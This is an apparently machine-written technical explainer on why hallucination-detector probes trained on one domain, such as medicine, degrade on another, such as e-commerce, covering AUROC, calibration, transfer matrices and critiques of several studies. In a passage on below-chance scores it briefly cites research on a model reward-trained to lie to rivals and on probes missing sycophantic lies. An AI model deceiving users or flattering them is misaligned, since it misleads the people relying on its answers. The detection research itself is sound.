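# Domain shift in hallucination detectors: why a probe trained on medical text may fail on e-commerce content

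## What a hallucination detector is and what changes with the subject

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by the source they were working from. A hallucination detector is a program that scores each answer for the risk of such an error. An operator can then hold back high-scoring answers or pass them to a person. Many detectors learn from labelled examples in a particular subject, such as medicine or law. Domain shift occurs when a detector is used on a different subject from the one in its training examples, and it often makes the detector much worse.

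A company that runs a medical assistant might want to reuse its hallucination detector, trained on a language model's answers to medical questions, in a new online shopping assistant that tells customers whether a charger fits their laptop or a jacket is waterproof. No published test of exactly this move seems to exist, so the evidence has to come from similar ones. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) applied detectors trained on general-knowledge questions to biomedical ones, and the detectors that rely on the model's internal representation of the answer degraded sharply.

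### How a probe is built

The company's detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. Hidden states are the long vectors of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers as it processes a text. The classifier is usually logistic regression. Building a probe takes five steps.

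1. Collect answers. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, put 5,000 training questions from a trivia dataset to a model and kept what it wrote from memory. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used ready-made answers instead. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with its correct answer and with one of the wrong options, and asked the model whether the answer was medically correct.
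2. Label each answer as hallucinated or correct. Exam options come with their labels. For free text, Suresh and colleagues compared each answer with a reference and counted it as correct if the two shared enough words.
3. Record the hidden state at one layer. The builder also has to pick a token: the last one of the answer in the trivia experiment, the last one of the question in the medical one. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, averaged over all the tokens of the answer at a middle layer.
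4. Fit the logistic regression. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the basic form, p = σ(w · h). Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Many versions add a constant inside the brackets.
5. Choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an answer. Suresh and colleagues took the value that worked best on held-out examples from the same dataset as the training examples.

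The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far an answer's hidden state lies along it. The company used medical examples to set both the direction and the threshold. The probe may also memorise its training examples, since a hidden state has thousands of components and the training set may have only a few thousand answers. Rathmayr and colleagues, who had 15,090 labelled answers, compressed each hidden state to 512 numbers to prevent this.

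### Detectors that use other signals

A sentence-embedding detector needs only the text of the question and answer, which a separate encoder turns into two points. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compares the direction from one point to the other with the average direction in a set of verified question-answer pairs. Uncertainty detectors use the model's output probabilities, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that the sampling method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer.

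An entailment model estimates whether a source document supports an answer. In theory, this suits a shop, which has a record for every product that answers can be checked against, while a medical assistant that answers from memory has no such document.

### What differs between medical and shop text

Medical and e-commerce text differ in vocabulary and in the form of the answers. Medical training data often consists of exam questions with short answers. A shopping assistant replies over many turns, quotes prices and reports actions, such as adding two of an item to the cart.

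What makes an answer wrong probably matters more. A medical answer is wrong when it conflicts with medical knowledge, for example by giving a dangerous dose, and much of that knowledge is in the kind of textbooks that models learn from. A shop answer, by contrast, is wrong when it conflicts with a product record. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, built a simulated store with 10,000 products to check answers claim by claim. Their software compares claims about actions with the log of what the assistant did, and claims about price, stock or the cart with the catalogue and the cart's contents. For claims about a product's attributes, a second language model compares the wording with the product's row in the catalogue. *RealWorldShop* (2026) sets a similar standard in the assistant's instructions, which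 forbid inventing compatibility, delivery times or certifications.

A model's weights don't contain this morning's stock level. Unless the prompt includes that record, the hidden state cannot contain it either, and a probe can at most detect signs that the model is guessing. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of hallucination benchmarks and detectors, separates factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (support from the supplied source). If the catalogue gives the wrong weight for a laptop, an assistant that repeats it is faithful but factually wrong.

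Product answers are also prone to an error that barely changes the sentence embedding. Marín describes this error in technical fields, where a wrong answer keeps the whole sentence template and changes only the content of one slot. His test data includes no shopping questions, but a reply that says a battery lasts 20 hours instead of 12 fits this pattern.

Whether "I don't know" counts as a good reply can also vary. *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG* (2025) treats it as the right reply to any part of a question that the retrieved material cannot answer. Suresh and colleagues gave refusals the same label as hallucinations, because they wanted to find correct answers where these existed. Refusals were rare in most of their data, but they may be common in a shop with incomplete records. A probe trained on these labels could then flag some of the assistant's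 better replies.

The base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, also changes with both the subject and the model. On the same trivia questions, Suresh and colleagues found that one model hallucinated 25.7% of its answers and another 85.4%. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated store, the rate of unsupported attribute claims ranged from 5.0% to 25.2% across eight models, according to a language-model judge that they had not checked against human labels.

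The model that wrote the answer may also differ. A probe's weights are fitted to the hidden states of one model. If the shop uses another, its hidden-state vectors may have a different length, and a closed commercial model does not expose them at all. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this problem by running the finished text through a second, open model and probing that one. Their probes still require the input text in a fixed layout, and an accidental mismatch in numeric precision lowered accuracy during development.

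Moving from medical text to e-commerce content changes several things, and the domain, in the strict sense of subject matter, is only one of them. The task format (such as multiple choice or open conversation), the dataset and the model that wrote the text can all change while the subject stays the same. Researchers often don't separate these changes, because the easiest experiment is to train on one benchmark and test on another. Mishra and colleagues separated some of them within medicine. Their probe lost about seven times as much performance on one other medical exam as it did on unfamiliar specialties within the same exam.

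Datasets also differ in how their wrong answers are produced. Exam writers wrote the wrong options in those medical questions to look plausible to candidates, whereas a shop assistant's errors are unplanned. Mishra and colleagues leave open how well a probe trained on deliberately written errors would detect unplanned ones.

### Ranking, threshold and probability

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is what random scores would give, and at 1.0 every hallucinated answer scores above every correct one. (Mishra and colleagues score correctness instead of error, so their definition runs the other way round, with the same result.)

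Five answers are enough to compute it. The table gives them an original set of scores and two altered sets.

| Answer | Status | Original score | Halved | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| B | correct | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| C | hallucinated | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| D | correct | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| E | correct | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Pairing each of the two hallucinated answers (A and C) with each of the three correct ones (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores above all three correct answers, while C scores above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

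With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C, catching both hallucinations and raising one false alarm. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the detector now flags nothing at the same threshold.

The stretched scores keep the same order and the same three flags, but they no longer work as probabilities. Scores are accurate probabilities if, among answers that score about 0.7, about 70% are hallucinated. Two of the three flagged answers are hallucinated, which is close to their average score of 0.73 in the original column but far below their average of 0.98 in the stretched column.

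Even on familiar material, real detectors can rank answers well but have inaccurate scores or a poorly placed threshold. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions in the style of their training data. Across four styles of writing, however, their raw scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.34 on average, and for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues ranked answers better than a rival that marks unsupported passages, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864, but at a threshold of 0.5 its F1 was lower, at 0.763 against 0.792. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught.

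The base rate of hallucinations also affects a detector's F1. About 35% of the answers in that test were hallucinated, but two of the models that wrote them hallucinated only about 10% of the time, and on their answers the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40. Such a drop is partly arithmetic, because when hallucinations are rarer, the same false-alarm rate produces more false flags for each true one. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a company that checked only AUROC before deploying its detector would miss this effect.

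### Recalibrating and refitting

The repair depends on which property has failed. If the threshold is wrong or the probabilities are inaccurate, the company can recalibrate by changing the threshold or the map from score to probability, without changing the probe's weights. A map that preserves the order of the scores does not change the AUROC, so neither it nor a new threshold will fix a probe that ranks shop answers no better than chance. For that, the company has to refit the probe by labelling some shop answers and retraining the weights.

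The literature uses "calibration" for both refitting a probe and rescaling its scores. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, conclude that detectors built on individual neurons "must be calibrated per domain", by which they mean collecting labels in the new domain and retraining the classifier. Retraining is necessary because mean AUROC is 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. When Mishra and colleagues call calibration mandatory, they mean methods such as Platt scaling, which uses held-out answers to fit a simple curve from scores to probabilities and leaves the probe unchanged. A team that followed Vaddi and Vaddi's advice by only rescaling would still have nearly random scores in the new domain, however carefully it tuned the cutoff.

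Refitting a detector requires labels, which may tie it more closely to the data they came from. Belikova and Rykov compare detector types by the supervision they need. Prompted language models and sampling methods may need no training, probes need a fairly small labelled set, and fine-tuned text classifiers need many more labels. In their account, more supervision often raises accuracy on data like the training data and makes a detector less portable to other models, domains and definitions of the label. This is a judgement from reading the literature, which their one experiment did not test. The experiment concerned how to score detectors that mark erroneous passages.

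The gain at home is easy to illustrate. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked four open models outright whether an answer contained unsupported material, the replies gave AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73. Probes on the same four models, trained on the 15,090 labelled answers, reached 0.88 to 0.89 on test answers from the same benchmark. (They credit the hidden states for this, but the labels must have helped.)

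The loss of portability is less consistent. Suresh and colleagues compared their own supervised detector, which reads the hidden states of all layers at once, with semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict a model's uncertainty and need no correctness labels. On datasets outside the training data, the supervised detector beat the probes with all five models, by 15% to 45% in AUROC, although by the rule of thumb the probes should have transferred better.

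## Training on one domain and testing on the others

The basic test of a detector in a new domain is a transfer matrix, a table of AUROC values with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal cells show how well each detector works in its own domain, and the other cells show how well it works elsewhere. The company with the medical probe would need only a two-by-two matrix, while Vaddi and Vaddi built a six-by-six one.

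### How the experiment works

Vaddi and Vaddi's probe reads individual neurons instead of whole hidden states. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes one number, its activation, multiplies its fixed vector of output weights by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported in *H-Neurons* that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it would answer a trivia question wrongly. To test whether such neurons also predict wrong answers in other subjects, Vaddi and Vaddi took 1,000 questions from a benchmark in each of six domains.

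| Domain | Benchmark | Task | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | answer a trivia question | free text |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | identify the holding of a court case | one of five options |
| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | classify the sentiment of a sentence | one of three labels |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | answer a school science question | one of four options |
| Moral | ETHICS | judge an everyday action | one of two labels |
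| Code | Devign | say whether code has a vulnerability | one of two labels |

Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. For each model, the experiment then had four steps.

1. Compare each answer with the benchmark's reference and label it as hallucinated if it is wrong.
2. Score every neuron on every answer as s = a · ‖w‖, where a is the neuron's activation and ‖w‖ is the length of its vector of output weights. The score is large when the neuron is active and its output can move the hidden state a long way. Since ‖w‖ is fixed for each neuron, only the activation differs between answers.
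3. Fit a logistic regression to these scores in one domain, with an L1 penalty. The penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the error that the fitting procedure minimises, which drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons whose weights stay above or below zero are the selected ones. Cross-validation within the training domain sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Test the resulting probe on held-out answers from all six domains.

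This gives 36 cells for each model and 180 in total. Averaged over the five models, the matrix looks like this.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
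| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The transfer gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells. The six diagonal values add up to 4.701, so their mean is 0.783. The other 30 add up to 16.899, with a mean of 0.563. The gap is therefore 0.220.

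The probe's advantage over the chance level of 0.5 falls from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of about 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the probe's discriminative power, which understates it because they divide the drop of 0.220 by the full score of 0.783 instead of by the part above chance.

All five models show the gap. It is smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.160, and largest for Phi-3.5-mini, at 0.294. It doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Even the probe trained on code gets only 0.585 on the code benchmark, but the gap doesn't depend on that benchmark. Without its row and column, the mean is 0.823 within domains and 0.590 across them, so the gap grows slightly, to 0.234.

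Probes transferred best between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. With Mistral-7B the scores were 0.873 and 0.845, close to what the probes achieved on the domains they were trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and scientific questions draw on similar reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice benchmarks of the six, and the effect of similar reasoning can't be separated from that of the shared format in these results.

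### Scores below chance

Only two cells in the averaged matrix are below 0.5, both only slightly, but the averages hide large differences between models. Of the 150 cross-domain cells in the five separate matrices, 42 are below 0.5 and ten are below 0.4. The lowest is 0.210, for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions with Nemotron-Mini-4B. The same transfer gives 0.662 with Qwen2.5-3B.

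Sampling error can't explain the lowest of these scores. Phi-3.5-mini's law probe has an AUROC of 0.256 on 192 answers to moral questions. If half of those answers were wrong, random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.210 carries information about errors, but in reverse, tending to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence of "active interference", in which the neurons that predict hallucination in one domain predict correct answers in another. It seems at least as likely to me that the probe tracks some other property, which goes with wrong answers in the training data and with right answers in the test data.

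Researchers studying probes for truth and lying have produced this effect on purpose. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model learned through reward training to give false answers to rivals. A truth probe fitted on its exchanges with allies then got an AUROC of 0.006 on its exchanges with rivals. With the labels reversed, the same probe would score 0.994 (1 − 0.006) as a detector of the answer the model was trained to give. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested whether earlier lie-detection probes could tell truth from compliance with instructions, and nearly all scored below chance.

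Suppose a medical model tends to hedge when it is wrong, so a probe trained on its answers learns to give hedged answers high hallucination scores. If a shopping assistant hedges when it has correctly read an incomplete product record, and sounds confident when it invents a battery life, the probe will give its correct answers higher scores than its invented ones.

Flipping the scores would turn 0.210 into 0.790, which is better than almost any transfer in the averaged matrix. But the company would first have to know that the ranking was reversed, and it can't learn this from the scores alone. The five scores in the earlier example (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2) gave an AUROC of 5/6. If the hallucinated answers were the ones at 0.6 and 0.2 instead, the AUROC would be 1/6, but the company would see the same five scores.

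Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. Even someone who knew the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data perfectly could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target without making assumptions about the shift. Those assumptions have to determine how likely each label is for each target input. The authors discuss two common ones:

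- Under label shift, only the base rate changes, and hallucinated answers look the same in both domains, as do correct ones. The AUROC would then be the same in both domains, so anyone who assumes label shift has assumed the problem away.
- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely to be hallucinated as before. The target inputs must also fall within the range of the source inputs. Hidden states from shop conversations may well lie outside the range that medical exam questions cover.

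The company also cannot rely on results from another model to decide whether to flip its probe's scores. The probe trained on law gets 0.256 on moral questions with Phi-3.5-mini but 0.779 with Nemotron-Mini-4B, so flipping the scores would fix the first detector and break the second.

A small labeled sample is enough to detect a strong reversal. With 25 hallucinated and 25 correct shop answers, random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of samples, so a reversal as strong as 0.210 would fall well below that range.

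### How much weight the study can bear

The most serious weakness is that the six domains are also six different tasks. Only the trivia questions require a model to state a fact in its own words, which is the usual setting for hallucination. On the financial benchmark, a "hallucination" is a misclassified sentiment, and on the moral benchmark it is a judgment that differs from the dataset's label. The gap of 0.220 therefore reflects changes in the task and the kind of error as well as in the subject.

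Classification tasks may also give the probe a shortcut. If a model labels too many pieces of code vulnerable, a probe can predict many of the model's errors from the label alone. That would raise the probe's score on the task it was trained on without teaching it anything useful about other tasks. Models also differ in which label they overuse, which might explain why transfer between the same two tasks varies so much from model to model.

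Many of the cells also rest on few answers, as the test sets range from 26 to 264 answers. The smallest is Llama-3.1-8B's set of moral questions, where random scores would give a result between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of samples, even if the two classes were equal in size. On those 26 answers, the probe trained on trivia scores 0.876 and the probe trained on moral questions scores 0.805, but the sample is too small for that difference to mean much.

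The robustness tables in the appendix don't fully agree with the main results. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentences, Vaddi and Vaddi report a within-domain AUROC of 0.890 in the main table but 0.662 in the appendix, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.529 to 0.777. Six of the 30 within-domain values in the main table lie outside the appendix's intervals, some above and some below. The overall average changes little, to 0.793, with the appendix's figures, so the discrepancy matters for individual values but not for the transfer gap.

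### Which neurons the method selects

Even with the smallest model, the probe receives about 322,000 neuron scores per answer and has at most 1,000 answers per domain to learn from. (The stated number for Llama-3.1-8B is 917,000, but 32 layers of 14,336 neurons make about 459,000.) With so many more features than examples, quite different sets of neurons can fit the training data about equally well.

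Vaddi and Vaddi checked this by retraining each probe with five random seeds and comparing the neurons it selected. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.467, which two sets of 100 neurons would reach if they shared about 64. Vaddi and Vaddi call this moderate agreement and conclude that the selected neurons reflect a real signal.

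The signal may be real without being tied to those particular neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. An L1 penalty chooses more or less arbitrarily among such near-duplicates. When they switched to an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated features, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were still among the top-ranked.

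Probes that select different neurons may still rely on the same mechanism. In the same experiments, the probes for biomedical and general web questions shared no neurons, yet the web probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on the biomedical questions.

The transfer matrix also can't settle whether hallucination has a universal neural signature. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that it doesn't, and they offer three possible reasons, based on where models store knowledge, how they reason and how well calibrated they are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows why failed transfers are not enough for that conclusion. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. One probe had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on transfer. But a single probe trained on all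 the datasets together did well on every one of them, so there was a shared signal that training on one dataset at a time had missed.

### Significance tests

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether each within-domain probe does better than chance. They shuffled the data 20 times, retrained the probe each time and counted how often the shuffled version did as well as the real one. They ran 60 of these tests, two for each of the 30 combinations of model and domain, one with direct questions and one with an instruction to reason step by step. In six of the 30 combinations, the two prompts produced identical answers. Vaddi and Vaddi report a p-value of .000 for 57 of the 60 tests.

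Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive the correct p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that did at least as well as the real data. With 20 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.0476, which is its value when b = 0.

Running 60 tests makes some false positives likely, so the authors applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and reported that 57 results remained significant. For 57 tied results out of 60 to pass at the 5% level, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 57/60, which is 0.0475. The correct p-value is 0.0476, slightly above this limit, so none of the 60 results would be significant after the correction.

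I doubt this means the probes don't work. The confidence intervals are better evidence, and 28 of the 30 for direct questions lie entirely above 0.5. The p-value for the transfer gap (below 0.001) comes from a separate test with 10,000 permutations and doesn't have this problem.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

If the selected neurons caused hallucinations, changing their activations should change how often a model hallucinates. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on three of their models with 200 held-out questions per domain, multiplying the activations by factors from 0 to 3. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate in their own domain by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons can indicate hallucination but can't be used to control it.

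They warn, based on the below-chance transfers, that suppressing neurons chosen in the wrong domain could increase hallucination. But when they switched neurons off and measured the effect in other domains, the hallucination rate changed by 0.01 percentage points, which undercuts that warning.

Other groups did find effects, though not quite the same ones. Gao and colleagues measured compliance instead of factual accuracy, and found that amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises or follow harmful instructions. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy, and found that switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered it on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. If these neurons caused hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy,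 to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with the neurons selected.

A detector can find errors without measuring their cause, as long as it measures a marker that keeps occurring alongside them. But a marker that doesn't cause the errors is less likely to occur alongside them in a new domain.

### The same method on open-ended questions

Transfer looks better when every dataset asks for free-text answers. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on trivia and also tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Across six models, accuracy averaged 78.8% on trivia and 71.4% on the biomedical questions, where guessing would give 50%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe Gao and colleagues' tests as limited to related question-answering benchmarks, but Gao and colleagues present BioASQ as a test of a different domain.

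Cavus and colleagues went further and tested every pairing of training and test domains for Gemma 3 4B, using biomedical text for both training and testing.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Trivia | Biomedical | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedical | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| Web questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

The transfer gap here is about 0.10, less than half of Vaddi and Vaddi's. The researchers measured it on a single model and made the task easier by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. A shop's customers will also ask questions that the assistant answers correctly only some of the time.

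The biomedical row is the closest of these results to the company's situation, and it is not encouraging. The biomedical probe was nearly perfect on its own domain but the worst of the three on the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinations it flags and the share of correct answers it passes, was 0.502 on trivia and 0.500 on web questions. Its ranking of the answers was still somewhat informative, but its yes-or-no decisions were no better than guesses.

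### What a sound matrix needs

Every cell, including those on the diagonal, should come from answers that played no part in training. A random split is not enough, because benchmarks often contain several versions of the same question, and these can land on both sides. When they do, the diagonal scores are too high and the transfer gap looks larger than it is. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) kept each group of related examples on one side of the split, including in the data for their transfer test across six domains. A shop would do the same with questions about the same product.

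Each cell also needs its own confidence interval. With equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, the 95% range for the AUROC of random scores is about 0.09 either side of 0.5 for 150 answers and 0.05 for about 500. Results for separate models should appear next to any average, since an average of 0.508 can include one model at 0.210 and another at 0.662.

The cells of a transfer matrix should contain AUROC or another measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a matrix of F1 scores for domains with base rates from 2.5% to 93%. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations get an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar domains and 0.06 on the domain with the fewest. Those scores mostly reflect how common hallucinations are, since a detector that flagged every answer would get 0.96 at a base rate of 93% and 0.05 at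 2.5%.

Each transfer result is best compared with the diagonal value for the test domain, which is the score of a probe trained on that domain. The biomedical probe falls from 0.969 on biomedical questions to 0.646 on web questions, but a probe trained on web questions scores only 0.702 on them. The change of domain therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the fall, and the rest comes from web questions being harder to judge. The trivia probe scores higher on biomedical questions (0.868) than on trivia, but still 0.10 below the biomedical probe.

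The company therefore needs enough labelled shop answers to train a second probe as well as to test the first. Suppose the medical probe scores 0.60 on held-out shop answers. If a probe trained on shop answers scores 0.90 on the same test, the change of domain is greatly reducing the medical probe's score. If the shop probe scores only 0.62, replacing the medical probe with it would gain almost nothing.

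## How far other detectors fall, and where they hold up

Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron probes lost about 78% of their advantage over chance when the domain changed. Other detectors have lost anywhere from almost none of their advantage to all of it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes for errors fail to generalise across datasets. Some of the worst results since then are in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025).

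### How a weak detector can get a good overall score

Dubanowska and colleagues worked mainly with RAGTruth, a collection of answers that should rely only on a text in the prompt. Human annotators marked every part of an answer that the text doesn't support. RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering everyday questions from short passages, summarising news articles, and describing a business from its listing on the review site Yelp.

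One of the detectors they tested, ReDeEP, is designed for this kind of answer. It measures how strongly the model attends to the supplied text and how much the feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training, change the hidden state. Weak attention and a large change give a high score. Another detector, SAPLMA, is a small neural network trained on hidden states. The table shows the AUROC of both on answers by Llama-2-7B, and of a third detector that flags every business description and nothing else.

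| Task | Hallucinated test answers | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Flag all business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 of 150 | 0.395 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Questions | 52 of 150 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| News summaries | 51 of 150 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.500 |
| All three together | 226 of 450 | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.712 |

Each detector scores higher on the whole test set than on any of its parts. AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every correct one, and in this test set about 73% of those pairs combine answers from different tasks. Since most business descriptions are hallucinated and most other answers aren't, a detector can get many of the mixed pairs right just by giving business descriptions high scores.

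The simple rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 correct ones (87.9%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, which here is 0.712. The best score that ReDeEP's developers published for the same model is 0.746, so most of that result could come from recognising the task.

A detector can easily recognise which task a prompt comes from. The business listings are in JSON, a structured data format, and when Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to pick out the JSON prompts from the model's last hidden state, it got an AUROC of 1.0. A company that tested its detector on a mixture of medical and shop answers could make the same mistake, because if the shop assistant hallucinated more often than the medical one, a detector that only recognised product records would look useful.

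*PARALLAX* (2026) checks for a related problem, that a probe may add nothing to what the wording already reveals. It compares each high-scoring probe with a baseline that uses only text embeddings, and treats a difference of less than 0.05 in AUROC as a warning sign.

### Near-chance transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested how detectors transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Language models answered the SQuAD questions, and a larger model judged their answers against reference answers. With Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.686 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD, but 0.514 when trained on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.795, and the one trained on SQuAD scored 0.448. The researchers conclude that none of the detectors does better than random outside its training distribution.

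That conclusion is too strong, because several of the scores that the paper labels AUC appear to be balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the two classes and, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. The clearest case is a classifier that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each hidden state into a long list of mostly inactive features. Its published precision and recall on RAGTruth's questions imply that it flagged 41 of 52 hallucinated answers and passed 62 of 98 correct ones. Those two shares average 0.7106, exactly the AUC in the paper. The logistic-regression probe's AUC also nearly always matches its balanced accuracy, so it is probably mislabeled too.

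A badly placed threshold can lower a detector's balanced accuracy to 0.5 even if the detector still ranks answers well. When the sparse-autoencoder classifier moved between RAGTruth's tasks, it flagged 899 of 900 answers. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.50, so the threshold was useless on the new tasks, but that measure doesn't reveal whether hallucinated answers still tended to score higher. They may have, as with Cavus and colleagues' biomedical probe, which still ranked answers to web questions better than chance when its yes-or-no decisions were no better than guesses.

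The figures for ReDeEP and SAPLMA do look like true AUROCs, and they are also poor:

- SAPLMA scored 0.552 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth. The paper gives no score for a SAPLMA trained on SQuAD, so the cost of the move is unknown. It may not have had much to lose, since it scored below 0.60 on each of the three RAGTruth tasks in the first table.
- ReDeEP needs settings that someone has tuned on example data. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on Dolly, another set of document-based answers, using settings tuned on Dolly. With settings tuned on RAGTruth it scored 0.501.
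- On SQuAD with Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP has the same AUROC of 0.516 in the transfer results and in the ordinary SQuAD results. It seems to have lost nothing there because it never worked.

The probes were also weak on the task they were trained on, and this weakness accounts for most of the gap between them and a useful detector. In the transfer tests between RAGTruth's tasks, the logistic-regression probe averaged 0.576 on its training task and 0.515 on the others.

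### Moving into medicine from general questions

A probe that works reasonably well on data like its training data can lose most of its value on biomedical questions. In *Shed-Hd*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B answer biomedical questions from BioASQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Jeopardy, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the references. A hallucination here is a factually wrong answer, whereas in RAGTruth it is an unsupported one.

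Their own detector, ShED-HD, uses the model's uncertainty instead of its hidden states. Before each token, it takes the probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ of the 100 most likely next tokens and computes their entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A small recurrent network then reads the first 64 entropy values in order, so it can respond to how uncertainty changes across the answer as well as how high it is.

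The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers. The first number in each cell is for a detector trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and the second is for one trained on other data.

| Detector | BioASQ | TriviaQA | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShED-HD | 0.696 → 0.651 | 0.694 → 0.668 | 0.681 → 0.679 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.677 → 0.542 | 0.703 → 0.655 | 0.698 → 0.646 |
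| Semantic entropy probe | 0.605 → 0.519 | 0.645 → 0.622 | 0.656 → 0.586 |
| Semantic entropy from ten sampled answers | 0.607 | 0.732 | 0.684 |

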